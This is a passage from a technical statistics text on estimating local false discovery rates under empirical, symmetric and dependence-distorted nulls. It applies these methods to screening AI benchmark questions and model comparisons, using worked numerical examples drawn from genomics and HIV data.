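The logarithm appears because long lists require extreme thresholds. If an analyst overestimates σ by a small fraction e, the estimated null density at t standard deviations from the centre is too high by a factor of about exp(t²e). With n tests, the strictest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is at about t² = 2 log n. A set of k non-null cases can shift the median-based estimates by a fraction of about k/n. The error at the threshold is therefore a factor of roughly

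exp(2 (k/n) log n)

which is close to 1 only when k is much smaller than n/log n.

For a thousand tests, n/log n is about 145, or 14% of the list. For a million, it is about 72,000, or 7%. The share falls as n rises, so a longer list makes the worst case slightly harder. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem contains constants that nobody has worked out. It does not imply that 60,000 non-null cases in a million are safe or that 80,000 are hopeless. As practical advice, Roquain and Verzelen say that blindly applying an empirical null is questionable once non-null cases make up around 10% of the data.

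Their illustration has 1,000 tests. The 850 null values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the 150 non-null values are centred on 6 and −2 in equal numbers. Using the wrong mean and standard deviation can add many false findings or lose many true ones, while the median-based estimates come close to the informed analyst's result. But these estimates are still biased, and with unlimited data from this mixture they would converge to a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 2.31. For a value of 7, which is three true standard deviations above the null mean, the correct lfdr is 0.12, but the biased null gives 0.35 even if the analyst knows π0 and f exactly. At a cutoff of 0.2, the analyst would not flag this value, no matter how many tests they added.

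Efron's formulas imply tiny standard errors for a million tests, but those standard errors don't account for this kind of bias. Jin and Cai (2007), in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects*, point out that Efron's estimators generally do not converge to the true null if the share of non-null cases stays fixed as the number of tests grows (quoted in Kotekal and Gao, 2024, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*).

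An analyst can always control the FDR by reporting nothing, so the difficulty is controlling it without losing real findings. Suppose a procedure keeps the FDR low on every long list in which up to a quarter of the cases are non-null. Roquain and Verzelen prove that on some list with far fewer non-null cases, the procedure has at least a 40% chance of finding none of them, although the informed analyst would almost certainly find many. A procedure that controls the FDR on badly contaminated benchmarks therefore cannot also have full power on all clean ones.

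The theorem describes the worst case, and extra knowledge can allow reliable control with many more non-null tests. If the analyst knows σ and needs to estimate only θ, the limit rises to the order of n/√(log n), about 269,000 in a million. Roquain and Verzelen report from earlier work with two colleagues that if non-null cases can only push z-values in one direction, reliable control is possible even when half the tests are non-null. Many fault tests meet this condition. For example, a wrong answer key should only make strong models look worse on a question.

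Kotekal and Gao reach a more hopeful result by instead assuming that every z-value has the same amount of normal noise and that non-null cases differ only in their means. This rules out the second mixture above, since z-values with full noise can't cluster more tightly than the nulls. With enough tests, the analyst can then estimate σ as accurately as desired, as long as fewer than half are non-null. The same is true of θ if the number of non-null cases is below half the total by much more than √n, which is 1,000 for a million tests.

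However, estimates can converge slowly to the true null. In earlier work by Cai and Jin, the squared error shrinks only as a power of 1/log n, where n is the number of tests, and log n only doubles between a thousand tests and a million. The assumption of equal noise would also fail for the near-identical models described above.

### Checking whether the null matters

An analyst can find out how much this ambiguity affects a particular dataset. Roquain and Verzelen construct a confidence region, which is a set of null distributions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The analyst first sets k, an upper limit on the number of non-null tests, so at least n − k of the n tests must follow the null. For each candidate null, the analyst subtracts the counts expected from n − k null tests from the observed counts, and rules out the candidate if the result is negative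 anywhere by more than sampling error could explain.

The next step is to repeat the screening with each surviving null. The experiments set k to 10% of the tests and used Benjamini-Hochberg at a level of 0.1. In a simulated set of 10,000 tests whose non-null z-values followed N(3,1), every surviving null gave at least 532 findings, so the choice between them hardly mattered. In a simulated set built to be ambiguous, the surviving nulls included both N(0,1), which gave some findings, and the true null, which had a standard deviation of 1.26 and gave none. In real data on 3,051 genes from a leukemia study, no surviving null gave any findings, while the HIV data with 7,680 genes supported at least some.

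An evaluator could apply the same check to the lfdr by computing it for each question under every surviving null and deleting only the questions that fall below the cutoff under all of them. This requires a defensible value of k, perhaps from a manual audit like the one that found about 5% of GSM8K questions invalid. The method assumes that the tests are independent, but not that the null is normal. More data will narrow the region, but it can't rule out nulls that are truly compatible with the histogram, so it won't resolve an ambiguous dataset.

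### Exactly zero and negligible effects

The null share π0 raises a similar problem, because the zero assumption makes the software count small real effects as null. In *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption*, Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh (2024) worked out what the software estimates in that case.

Let x be the size of a true effect in standard errors. They treat the effect as "active" with probability

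1 − exp(−x²/2)

which is 0 for an effect of exactly zero, 12% for half a standard error, 39% for one and 86% for two. If effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, the usual software estimates the probability that an effect is inactive given its z-value. This is always at least as high as the probability that the effect is exactly zero. For a z-value of 3, it is roughly the probability that the true effect is smaller than half a standard error.

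The share of inactive effects can be much larger than the share of exact nulls. In one of their examples, 40% of effects are not zero but only about 12% are active, so an estimate of π0 would settle near 0.88 when the share of exact nulls is 0.60. In another, they simulated 10,000 tests with many tiny effects and no exact zeros. The true probability of an exact null was zero for every test, yet locfdr, fdrtool and qvalue all reported values far above zero. The packages were working correctly, but no dataset can separate exact zeros from minute effects. The probability of inactivity is much easier to estimate, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

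For comparisons between models, "negligible" therefore depends on the size of the test set. Suppose two models have accuracies near 80%, their true difference is half a percentage point, and each answers its own random sample of questions:

| Questions per model | Standard error of the difference | True difference in standard errors | Chance of counting as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 points | 0.12 | 1% |
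| 14,000 | 0.48 points | 1.05 | 42% |
| 1,400,000 | 0.048 points | 10.5 | nearly 100% |

Different models are rarely exactly equal, so few comparisons on large test sets behave like true nulls. Similarly, Kotekal and Gao describe a growing view in genetics that many traits depend on a very large number of variants with small effects, which makes it inappropriate to assume that real effects are rare.

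Neither standard null works well when many true differences are small but nonzero. With N(0,1), the estimated π0 falls towards zero and nearly every comparison gets a low lfdr, including those where the difference is too small to matter. An empirical null errs the other way by treating small differences as noise. Several statisticians have suggested fixing a margin in advance and estimating the probability that the true effect is within it. For a leaderboard, the margin could be one percentage point, which would mean the same thing whether a benchmark had 200 questions or a million.

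### A null known only to be symmetric

An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the null may still know that it is symmetric about zero. Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, show how to use this. Suppose non-null cases mostly produce positive values, and take some positive value w. By symmetry, null cases are as common near −w as near w, so f0(w) can be replaced with f0(−w):

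lfdr(w) = π0 f0(−w) / f(w) ≤ f(−w) / f(w)

The inequality holds because f(−w) includes all the null cases near −w and possibly some non-null ones. Both parts of the bound come directly from the data. If 200 tests have values near w and 40 have values near −w, the lfdr at w is at most about 0.2. This ratio is noisy in the tails, so the recommended method is a logistic regression that predicts the sign of each value from its size.

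The bound is useful when few non-null cases fall on the negative side. Suppose 90% of values follow N(0,1) and the rest follow N(2.5,1). At w = 2.5, the lfdr and the bound are both 0.28. If a fifth of the non-null cases are instead centred on −2.5, the lfdr rises to 0.33 and the bound to 0.50. If the non-null cases are split evenly between the two sides, the bound is 1 everywhere and the method can't detect anything.

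Their study of real protein data applies the method to chemists' measurements of how strongly a compound bound to 14,747 sites on proteins. In such experiments, chemists commonly select sites where a ratio of two measurements exceeds 4. At a ratio of exactly 4, the estimated bound on the local false discovery rate was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.56), so about half the sites at the cutoff could be false discoveries.

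This approach suits some AI signals much better than others. In the reward-model audit by Zang and colleagues, a harmless perturbation should raise the model's confidence about as often as it lowers it, and the audit's random sign flips already rely on this symmetry. An evaluator could compare the number of large drops in confidence with the number of equally large rises. The method usually fails for ordinary comparisons between models, because the order of subtraction is arbitrary and real differences therefore fall on both sides of zero. It could work for upgrades, with the old version's score subtracted from the new one's, if nearly all real changes were improvements.

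The proofs allow weak dependence, as long as the overall distribution of values converges as the list grows. Symmetry alone can't identify the true null share or the true lfdr, because many different mixtures with a symmetric null produce the same distribution of values. The bound equals the lfdr for the mixture with the largest possible symmetric part, provided that values near w are always at least as common as values near −w.

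### Faults that most signals share

Roquain and Verzelen define the null as the distribution that more than half of the tests share. Under an empirical null, a "fault" is therefore a departure from the majority, and a fault that affects most signals becomes part of the null.

Suppose grading software rejects a common way of writing correct answers, and this fault affects 60% of a benchmark's questions, raising their z-values by 2 on average. The z-values of the faulty questions follow N(2,1), and those of the sound questions follow N(0,1). With the correct null, N(0,1), a question with z = 3 has an lfdr of 0.01 and is almost certainly faulty. An empirical null fitted perfectly to the majority would be N(2,1), which would give the same question an lfdr of 0.99. A question with z = −1, which is almost certainly sound, would get an lfdr of 0.03. An evaluator using this empirical null in a two-sided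 screen would keep most of the faulty questions and delete some of the sound ones.

Fitting a separate null to each benchmark protects against differences in noise but makes this problem worse. If one benchmark in fifty has faulty grading software, its questions stand out against a null fitted to all fifty, but not against a null fitted to that benchmark alone. Faults on this scale occur. For example, a change of evaluation software moved LLaMA 65B's MMLU score by 15 points. The evaluator should therefore treat the fitted mean and standard deviation of each benchmark's null as results, and investigate any benchmark whose mean is far from 0 or whose standard deviation is far from 1.

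An unusual fitted null does not prove a fault, because random noise that affects many tests at once can also shift or narrow the whole histogram. Removing the shift is correct only if it comes from noise rather than a fault, and we can't tell from the z-values which caused it.

A null fixed in advance by theory avoids this problem if the theory is right. So does the symmetric-null method, which keeps its centre at zero. If a perturbation damages nearly every reward model, large drops in confidence will far outnumber large rises, and the bound will be low. An empirical null would instead move its centre to the typical drop and flag few problems. But symmetry about zero is not a safe assumption for benchmark questions. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so a measure of that advantage is not centred on zero.

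An evaluator could estimate the null using only questions that people have verified by hand, drawing questions at random and keeping 400 that prove to be sound. If their z-values were independent and roughly normal, this would give the null's mean to within about 0.05 and its standard deviation to within about 4%, which is ample for detecting a shift of 2. People would have to check every step from question to score, because an expert who reads only the question and the answer key will not notice that the software rejects correct answers.

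## Theory: what happens when the tests are dependent

Chance variation that many tests share can shift a whole histogram of z-values, just as a shared fault can. Tests in AI evaluations are often dependent because the same few dozen models may answer every question in a benchmark, and one grading program usually marks all their answers. If the sampled questions happen to favor one model, that luck affects every comparison that includes it.

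The lfdr formula is still correct when the tests are dependent, because the ratio π0 f0(z) / f(z) involves only each test's marginal distribution, which is the distribution of its z-value ignoring all other tests. Expected counts add up even under dependence. If each of a million tests has a 0.09% chance of being null and landing in a certain bin, we expect 900 null cases there whether or not the tests are independent.

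Dependence causes trouble in estimation because the analyst has only one histogram and must treat it as the average one. Efron notes that the estimate requires only that the fitted density converge to the true f as the list of tests grows. The estimate does waste some information, since each z-value is also evidence about the tests correlated with it. *Empirical Bayes methods for controlling the false discovery rate with dependent data* (Tang and Zhang, 2007) proposes an estimator that uses this information.

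### When the histogram settles

Statisticians call tests weakly dependent when the histogram converges in this way. Xiang and colleagues use a definition that requires the share of values at or below any given point to approach its expected value as the list grows, both for the whole list and for the null cases alone. Storey and colleagues proved in 2004 that the q-value procedure controls the FDR under weak dependence, according to *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026).

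The histogram of many standard normal z-values converges to the standard normal curve if the mean absolute correlation over all pairs falls to zero as the number of tests grows. *The Empirical Distribution of a Large Number of Correlated Normal Variables* (Azriel and Schwartzman, 2015) proves this result, and *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) restates the condition. Individual correlations can be strong as long as few pairs have them. For example, if a million tests fall into 10,000 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the mean absolute correlation is about 0.00005. With ten groups of 100,000, it is about 0.05, and adding more tests to those ten groups does not reduce it.

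If the correlations don't fade, the histogram still converges, but to a random mixture of normal curves that depends on hidden variables. Adding tests to the same study traces that curve more precisely, but rerunning the study would draw new values of the hidden variables and produce a different curve. In *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, Sun and Stephens (2018) simulated sets of 10,000 correlated null z-values, each of which followed N(0,1) on its own. The histograms could still differ substantially from N(0,1), and the paper presents an estimator that models this distortion.

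### How correlation changes the width of the null

In 2007 Efron showed that the main effect of correlation is to make the null histogram too wide in some datasets and too narrow in others. He summarised all the correlations in one number, the root-mean-square correlation α. If ρ_ij is the correlation between the z-values of tests i and j, then

α² = average of ρ_ij² over all pairs of tests

Squares appear because the width of a histogram depends on the squared z-values. If two standard normal z-values have correlation ρ, their squares have covariance 2ρ². Adding this up over N null tests gives

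Var(average of z²) = (2/N) × [1 + (N − 1)α²]

The average itself has expected value 1, so the theoretical null is right on average. On a long list, however, its variance is close to 2α² and not to zero. Efron's approximation is that the null z-values in any one dataset behave like draws from a normal curve with variance

σ0² = 1 + √2 A

where A is a random quantity, fixed within a dataset, with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Negative correlations do as much harm as positive ones, since both have positive squares.

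Independent tests would give the average of z² a variance of 2/N. The correlated list is therefore only as informative about its null's width as a shorter independent list of length

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)α²]

This can never exceed 1/α², however many tests the analyst adds. Efron, in *Row and Column Correlations*, derived the same expression for the accuracy of estimated covariances, and found that the heart study's 20,426 genes were worth about 17 independent ones. Applying the formulas to three of his studies gives the following, where the last column covers one standard deviation of the variance either side of 1:

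| Study | Tests | α | N_eff | Typical SD of null histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 6,033 | 0.02 | about 1,770 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Breast cancer | 3,226 | 0.153 | about 42 | 0.88 to 1.10 |
| Heart disease | 20,426 | 0.241 | about 17 | 0.81 to 1.16 |

Efron compares the breast cancer figure to ten independent groups of genes with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to just 1.10 more than doubles the share of null cases beyond ±3.

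The fitted nulls for the breast cancer and heart data had standard deviations of 1.58 and 1.57, far outside these ranges. Correlation between genes is probably not the main reason. In the heart study, Efron tested for and found correlation between the samples, which are tissue readings from different people, and he judged it sufficient to explain the extra width. The usual standard error assumes independent samples. If they are positively correlated, the standard error is too small and the null histogram will tend to be too wide in every rerun, not just in some. A fault test based on 29 models has the same defect if ten of them are versions of one another.

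Correlation between genes is hard to tell apart from correlation between people. Efron proves that once the rows (genes) and columns (people) of the data table are standardised, the sample correlations between rows have the same mean and variance as those between columns. Correlated genes can therefore make independent people look correlated. Two of the heart study's samples had a correlation of 0.805, and even that was only borderline statistically significant.

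An evaluator can estimate α from a response matrix, because the correlation between two t-statistics is close to the correlation between the underlying rows of data, as Long (2020), in *Estimation Accuracy in Multiple Testing Problems*, explains. The raw figure will be too high when there are few columns. If c is the root-mean-square sample correlation and n the number of columns, Efron's correction is

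α² ≈ [n/(n − 1)] × [c² − 1/(n − 1)]

For 44 healthy people in the heart study, the correction lowered the estimate from 0.283 to 0.241. With 29 models, completely unrelated questions would still show a c of about 0.19. The correction assumes the columns are independent, which is doubtful for models from the same developer.

Efron's fuller treatment of 2010 splits the variance of each bin count into a part that exists under independence and a part that correlation adds. For null cases with correlations that average zero, and an expected count of ν in the bin at z, the main terms are

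Var(count) ≈ ν + ν² α² (z² − 1)² / 2

With a million null tests and bins of width 0.2, the expected count at z = 3 is 886. Independent noise makes the actual count vary by about 3%. A root-mean-square correlation of 0.1 makes it vary by 57%, and would do the same with a billion tests. The correlation term vanishes near z = ±1, where a slightly wider normal curve has almost the same height. So the middle of a histogram can look ordinary while the tail counts, on which the screening depends, are far from their expected values. In Long's lecture, which simulates 6,000 tests in 60 correlated blocks with α set to 0.1, the lfdr estimates scatter more widely than they do for independent tests.

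### One shared source of noise

The simplest case has a single hidden variable. Let every null z-value be

z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) e

where U is one standard normal draw that all the tests share and e is a separate draw for each test. In a set of fault tests, U might stand for the luck of which models happened to be in the response matrix. Each z-value follows N(0,1) exactly when taken alone, and any two have correlation ρ.

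If ρ is 0.1, α is also 0.1. In a dataset where U is 2, the null z-values have a mean of √0.1 × 2, or 0.63, and a standard deviation of √0.9, or 0.95. About 0.63% of null cases then exceed 3, compared with 0.13% under independence. In a million tests with 950,000 true nulls, about 6,000 null cases would exceed 3, compared with 1,280 under independence.

The lfdr estimates suffer even more. Take the earlier mixture, in which 5% of the z-values follow N(3,1), and let U affect those tests too. The table gives the lfdr at z = 3 that an analyst would report using N(0,1) and the correct π0, next to the real share of null cases among tests near that point:

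| U | Centre of null histogram | Null cases above 3 | Reported lfdr at 3 | Real share of nulls at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.63 | 0.006% | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63% | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The reported lfdr moves in the wrong direction, as it did when the analyst assumed too narrow a null. The findings at 3 look safest in the dataset where U is 2, even though half of them are false there. When U is −2, the analyst would discard highly reliable findings at a cutoff of 0.2.

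Averaged over all possible datasets, the lfdr at 3 is 0.17, as it was under independence. Efron objects to using that average because the analyst can see which sort of dataset has turned up. A histogram with its peak at 0.63 is strong evidence that U was large, and the relevant error rate is the one for datasets like it. The analyst should therefore condition on the observed centre and width, which an empirical null does automatically. A perfect fit gives a null of N(0.63, 0.95²), and the lfdr at 3 becomes 0.51.

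He tested the argument on simulated data with 2,700 null z-values, correlated as strongly as the breast cancer genes. The proportion of false findings rose and fell with the observed width of the central peak. A permutation null did not reveal this variation.

The argument is convincing when noise moved the peak, but other factors also affect the observed width. In the simulations of *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation*, the share of non-null cases made Efron's width measure almost always positive, a result that would normally suggest that correlation had widened the null. More correlation made the measure vary more from run to run but hardly changed its average.

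Dependence also affects which method is best for fitting the null. Cai and Jin (2010), in *Optimal rates of convergence for estimating the null density*, found that their estimator was more accurate than Efron's under weak to moderate correlation and less accurate under strong correlation. Their estimator has less bias but more variance, and correlation mainly increases the variance. This is a reason to keep Efron's cruder method for lists with a high α, even though its bias never disappears.

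### A million comparisons among 1,415 models

Suppose 1,415 models take a benchmark and an evaluator compares every pair, for a total of 1,415 × 1,414 / 2 = 1,000,405 tests. Most of these tests are redundant. If model A leads B by three points and B leads C by two, then A leads C by five. Given the differences between one reference model and each of the other 1,414, the evaluator can calculate the rest by subtraction, so there are only 1,414 independent contrasts.

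This sounds alarming, but the effect on the histogram is small if the models' errors are independent and have equal variance. Two comparisons with no model in common are then uncorrelated. Two that share a model have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the order of subtraction. Each comparison shares a model with 2,826 others, so

α² = 2,826 × 0.25 / 1,000,404 = 1/1,416

and α is about 0.027. N_eff comes to exactly 1,414. The match with the number of contrasts is no accident, because the average squared z-value over all pairs is the sample variance of the 1,415 model errors, divided by their true variance.

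Although the million tests would then be only about as informative as 1,414 independent ones, the standard deviation of the null histogram would typically be within 2% of its theoretical value. In the earlier example with an lfdr of 0.17 at z = 3, the true value in a typical dataset would be between about 0.15 and 0.20, and few decisions would depend on that difference.

Smaller leaderboards give less accurate estimates of the null. For n models, α is 1/√(n + 1), so 45 models give 0.147, nearly the figure for the breast cancer genes. Their 990 comparisons on one task are equivalent to 44 independent tests, and the estimate of the null's standard deviation will typically be about 10% too high or too low. Several hundred comparisons are enough to fit a null to one benchmark only if they come from many more than 45 models. Using sixteen tasks with independent errors would raise the equivalent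 number of independent tests to 704, but duplicate benchmarks would not increase it.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the models' errors are independent. Many models are fine-tuned from the same base model, and these tend to get the same questions right by luck. Suppose the 1,415 models belong to 20 families of equal size, and half the variance of each model's error is common to its family. For comparisons between models from different families, α then rises to about 0.12 and N_eff falls to about 73. With these values, a typical upward fluctuation widens the null distribution by 8% and doubles the number of null cases beyond 3.

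A shared question set can produce even coarser groups. The sampled questions might suit models that write out long chains of reasoning, which would shift every comparison between those models and the rest in the same direction. With only two groups and the same half-shared errors, α is 0.5 for comparisons between the groups, and nearly half a million tests are equivalent to four independent tests. A grader that gives higher scores to long answers would divide the models in much the same way, but its bias would persist on the next set of questions. If a grader lowers every model's score equally, the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. It does not cancel in fault tests of individual questions, where there may be no second score to subtract.

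To find out whether dependence matters, an evaluator should therefore look for families, question types and grader preferences before considering the number of pairs. One useful check is to compute α from groups of comparisons that share no model. If errors are independent, α should be close to zero.

### What the FDR guarantees still cover

Researchers have studied dependence more for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure than for the lfdr. Under independence, the procedure at level q keeps the FDR at or below π0 q. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that this bound also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a larger p-value on one null test must never make smaller p-values more likely on the other tests. *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2026) describes this as the only structure beyond independence that guarantees control for a finite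 number of tests.

One-sided comparisons of many models with a common baseline satisfy the condition if the models' errors are independent and normal, because the comparisons are then all positively correlated. A full set of pairwise comparisons does not satisfy it. For models A, B and C, A's lead over B and B's lead over C have a correlation of −0.5, because when B scores high by chance, the first lead shrinks and the second grows.

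For such cases Benjamini and Yekutieli offered a stricter version that is valid under any dependence whatever. It runs the same procedure but divides q by the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which is about 14.4 for a million tests. An analyst who wants an FDR of 0.1 has to run Benjamini-Hochberg at about 0.007. *Multiple testing* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this version as less powerful, and the loss on a long list is severe. In the earlier example, with 50,000 real differences whose z-values follow N(3,1), one-sided Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.1 sets its cutoff near z = 2.7 and finds about 30,800 of them. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version needs a z-value of about 3.8 and finds about 10,700.

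The factor of 14.4 can't be reduced without assuming something about the dependence, because some arrangements of p-values reach the bound. Correlated normal z-values inflate the FDR much less. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved the long-held belief that Benjamini-Hochberg needs no correction for two-sided tests of this kind. Its counterexample is a design in which one hidden variable affects every test. At a nominal level of 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once there are enough tests. The excess comes from rare datasets in which the hidden variable moves the z-values of null cases away from zero and those of real effects towards it.

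The violation is tiny, and later results suggest that it stays modest at ordinary levels. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proved that the worst-case FDR for two-sided normal tests is at least

q √(log(1/q)) / (2√π) + 0.65 q

apart from a remainder that becomes negligible relative to q as q shrinks. Without the remainder, this is about 1.25q at a level of 0.01 and 1.7q at a level of one in a million. The ratio to q grows without limit as q falls, so no fixed multiple of q can serve as a universal bound, but it grows extremely slowly. In the other direction, *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) gives an upper bound of order q log(1/q) that does not depend on the number of tests. An analyst with normal z-values can therefore make the FDR as small as desired by lowering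 q, even on an endlessly growing list, which the Benjamini-Yekutieli bound alone could not guarantee.

*A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) also gives a bound that does not depend on the number of tests, for correlations that fade with the distance between tests. The bound suits tests with a natural order, such as positions along a chromosome. The models on a leaderboard have no such order, and two entries far apart in the table can be near-copies of each other.

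All of these results concern the FDR, an average over many hypothetical datasets, and an average can stay on target while individual datasets miss it badly. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, measured the gap by simulating lists of 10,000 two-sided tests, 90% of them null, with five hidden variables. With q at 0.1, the target for the share of false findings was 0.09. The simulations, 4,000 for each level of correlation, came out as follows:

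| Root-mean-square correlation | Mean share of false findings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| 0.07 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| 0.14 | 0.089 | 0.073 |

The mean hardly changes because the procedure partly corrects itself. When the noise is unusually wide, the procedure makes more rejections and its cutoff moves inwards, to a region where the excess of null cases is proportionally smaller. This correction does not limit the spread, which is nearly as large as the target at a correlation of 0.14.

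Sun also gives an exact formula for the share of false findings in one dataset:

share of false findings = π0 q × (actual share of nulls beyond the cutoff) / (share that theory predicts)

In the one-factor example with U = 2, about 0.64% of null cases lie beyond ±3, compared with 0.27% under N(0,1). If two-sided Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.1 sets its cutoff at 3 and 95% of cases are null, about 22% of its findings are false. Benjamini-Yekutieli, with a cutoff near 3.8, would lower this to about 2% in the same dataset, but it would also discard most of the real differences.

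## Simulations and data with known answers

Anyone can check whether lfdr estimates are calibrated if they generated the data themselves or if a second dataset shows which findings were real.

### Calibration

The simulation of 3,000 tests in which q-values were so misleading was designed as a check of this kind. Xiang and colleagues drew 2,850 independent z-values from N(0,1) and 150 from N(2,1). For each test they computed a one-sided p-value, a q-value and an lfdr estimate, using a slightly modified version of Strimmer's fdrtool for the lfdr. They sorted each measure separately into forty bins of width 2.5%, counted the true nulls in each bin, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times.

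Close to a quarter of tests with an estimated lfdr near 25% were null, compared with about half of those with a q-value near 25%. P-values were even further from the actual share of nulls. By Bayes' rule, a test with a p-value of 0.05 in this design has an 84% chance of being null.

These conditions were easy for the lfdr because the software had the correct null and all the real effects were the same size. The 10,000 repetitions also average out the errors of individual runs. Only about 27 of the 3,000 tests in a typical run have a true lfdr below 0.25, so an analyst with a single list has few tests for estimating the part of the curve that matters.

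In a second example, the tests are dependent because they share variables, much as benchmark comparisons can share a model. Xiang and colleagues simulated 800 observations of 80 variables and tested, for each of the 3,160 pairs, whether the two variables were related after allowing for the other 78. For a test statistic near 3, the q-value was about 6%. Dividing the expected number of null cases by the height of the histogram gave an lfdr closer to 20%. This calculation used the true null share, 95%, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

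### HIV drug resistance

Real data rarely have known answers, but studies of drug resistance in HIV have approximate ones. For each of 16 drugs, researchers measured the resistance of between 630 and 850 virus samples and recorded the mutations in each sample. A separate dataset lists the mutations significantly more common in patients who have taken a given class of drug than in untreated patients. A mutation that causes resistance should usually be on that list.

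Xiang and colleagues, in their work on symmetric nulls, used this list to check discoveries made with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable, built to resemble the original statistically but have no effect. The analyst puts the real mutations and their knockoffs into one regression and scores each mutation by how much more important it looks than its knockoff. An irrelevant mutation is equally likely to score positive or negative, as the symmetric-null method requires.

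They took the discoveries for three drugs at an FDR target of 20% and split each set into thirds by score. The share of discoveries missing from the independent list rose from the strongest third to the weakest, and was very high just above the cutoff. The ratio of negative to positive scores in each third, which needs no outside data, followed roughly the same pattern.

They also estimated the symmetric-null bound on the lfdr as a smooth curve. The curve was above the observed share of unlisted mutations in all but one bin for the drug nelfinavir, and in nearly every bin when seven drugs were pooled. An upper bound should behave like this, but the list is an imperfect answer key. It covers whole classes of drugs, and a mutation that causes resistance could be too rare to appear on it.

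Accurate error bars were harder to get. In a related simulation with knockoffs, 95% confidence intervals from the usual formula missed the true value far too often over part of the range because the scores were dependent. Simulating new data from a fitted regression gave better standard errors, except for the largest scores.

### Separating correlated noise from real effects

An empirical null can adjust for noise that many tests share, but it assumes that the distorted null still follows a normal curve. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* shows that this assumption can be badly wrong in the tails. In one set of 10,000 correlated null z-values, the centre of the histogram looked like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6. About 43 of 10,000 independent draws from that curve would fall beyond the Bonferroni threshold, but none of the correlated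 z-values did.

Sun and Stephens therefore use a more flexible null, based on a formula that Armin Schwartzman published in 2010. If φ is the standard normal curve, the histogram of many correlated null z-values is approximately

φ(z) + w1 φ′(z) + w2 φ″(z)/√2 + w3 φ‴(z)/√6 + …

The weights vary randomly from one dataset to the next. The first shifts the histogram, the second widens or narrows it, and the third makes it lopsided. The variance of the k-th weight is the average of ρ^k over all pairs of tests, where ρ is the correlation between the two tests in a pair, so the later weights are usually small. The second weight is the random quantity A in Efron's formula for the width of the null.

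Every term in this sum quickly approaches zero as |z| grows. Correlation can therefore enlarge the shoulders of the histogram, where z-values are moderately large, but can hardly create a long tail. Large real effects do create long tails, and the software, cashr, uses this difference to separate the two. The analyst doesn't need to know any of the correlations. The software models the true effects as adaptive shrinkage does, alternates between fitting the effects and fitting the first ten weights until the results converge, and computes each lfdr with the fitted noise curve as the null.

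To test the method on realistic noise, Sun and Stephens took the activity of 10,000 genes in 119 human livers and repeatedly compared two random groups of five livers. Because the groups were random, no gene truly differed between them, but the z-values had the correlations of real genes. They then added known effects, using six distributions of effect size and leaving 50%, 90% or 99% of genes with no effect, which gave 6,000 simulated datasets. They set each method's target FDR to 0.1.

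The average share of false findings from Benjamini-Hochberg never exceeded the target. The average for ordinary adaptive shrinkage did in some settings, but it stayed below 0.2. The share varied much more in individual datasets, and cashr kept it closest to 0.1 in every setting. The differences were clearest when Sun and Stephens grouped the datasets by the width of the noise. Where the noise was unusually wide, Benjamini-Hochberg, qvalue and adaptive shrinkage, which ignore correlation, tended to make far too many false findings, while locfdr was too cautious and missed many real ones. Where the noise was narrow, the three methods that ignore correlation were too cautious.

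They also ran all five methods on two real datasets, again with a target of 0.1:

| Method | Findings in leukemia data (7,128 genes) | Findings in mouse heart data (17,191 genes) |
|---|---|---|
| cashr | 385 | 0 |
| locfdr | 282 | 0 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1,579 | 4,130 |
| qvalue | 1,972 | 6,502 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 3,346 | 17,191 |

The mouse study compared two samples from the left side of the heart with two from the right. Adaptive shrinkage classified every gene as a discovery, whereas cashr gave no gene an lfdr below 0.80. Nobody knows the right answer for either dataset, but the mouse histogram has broad shoulders and short tails, as correlated noise would produce. The normal null in locfdr fitted the histogram poorly and led to an impossible null share of 1.08.

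For AI evaluation, the main weakness of cashr is that it assumes each null z-value follows N(0,1) on its own. It can allow for luck that many comparisons share, but not for standard errors that are too small because some of the models behind a test are near-copies. It would also probably hide a widespread fault, such as a grader marking down most questions slightly, by including the shift in the noise curve. This is because the software puts no penalty on the first weight, which shifts the whole histogram, and its model of real effects is symmetric about zero.

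### Using the evidence in neighbouring tests

Correlation can also make screening more powerful, because one test's result contains information about the noise in another. *Inference with approximate local false discovery rates* (Karmakar, Heller and Rosset, 2022; revised version in *Biometrics*, 2025) proposes a way to use this information. The ordinary lfdr uses only a test's own z-value. The ideal version would condition on every z-value in the list, but computing it generally requires summing over every combination of null and non-null tests, and 1,000 tests have 2^1,000 combinations. The paper's compromise is to condition on a test's own z-value and those of its N nearest neighbours on each side. With N = 2, the sum for each test has only 32 combinations, and the total work grows in proportion to the length of the list.

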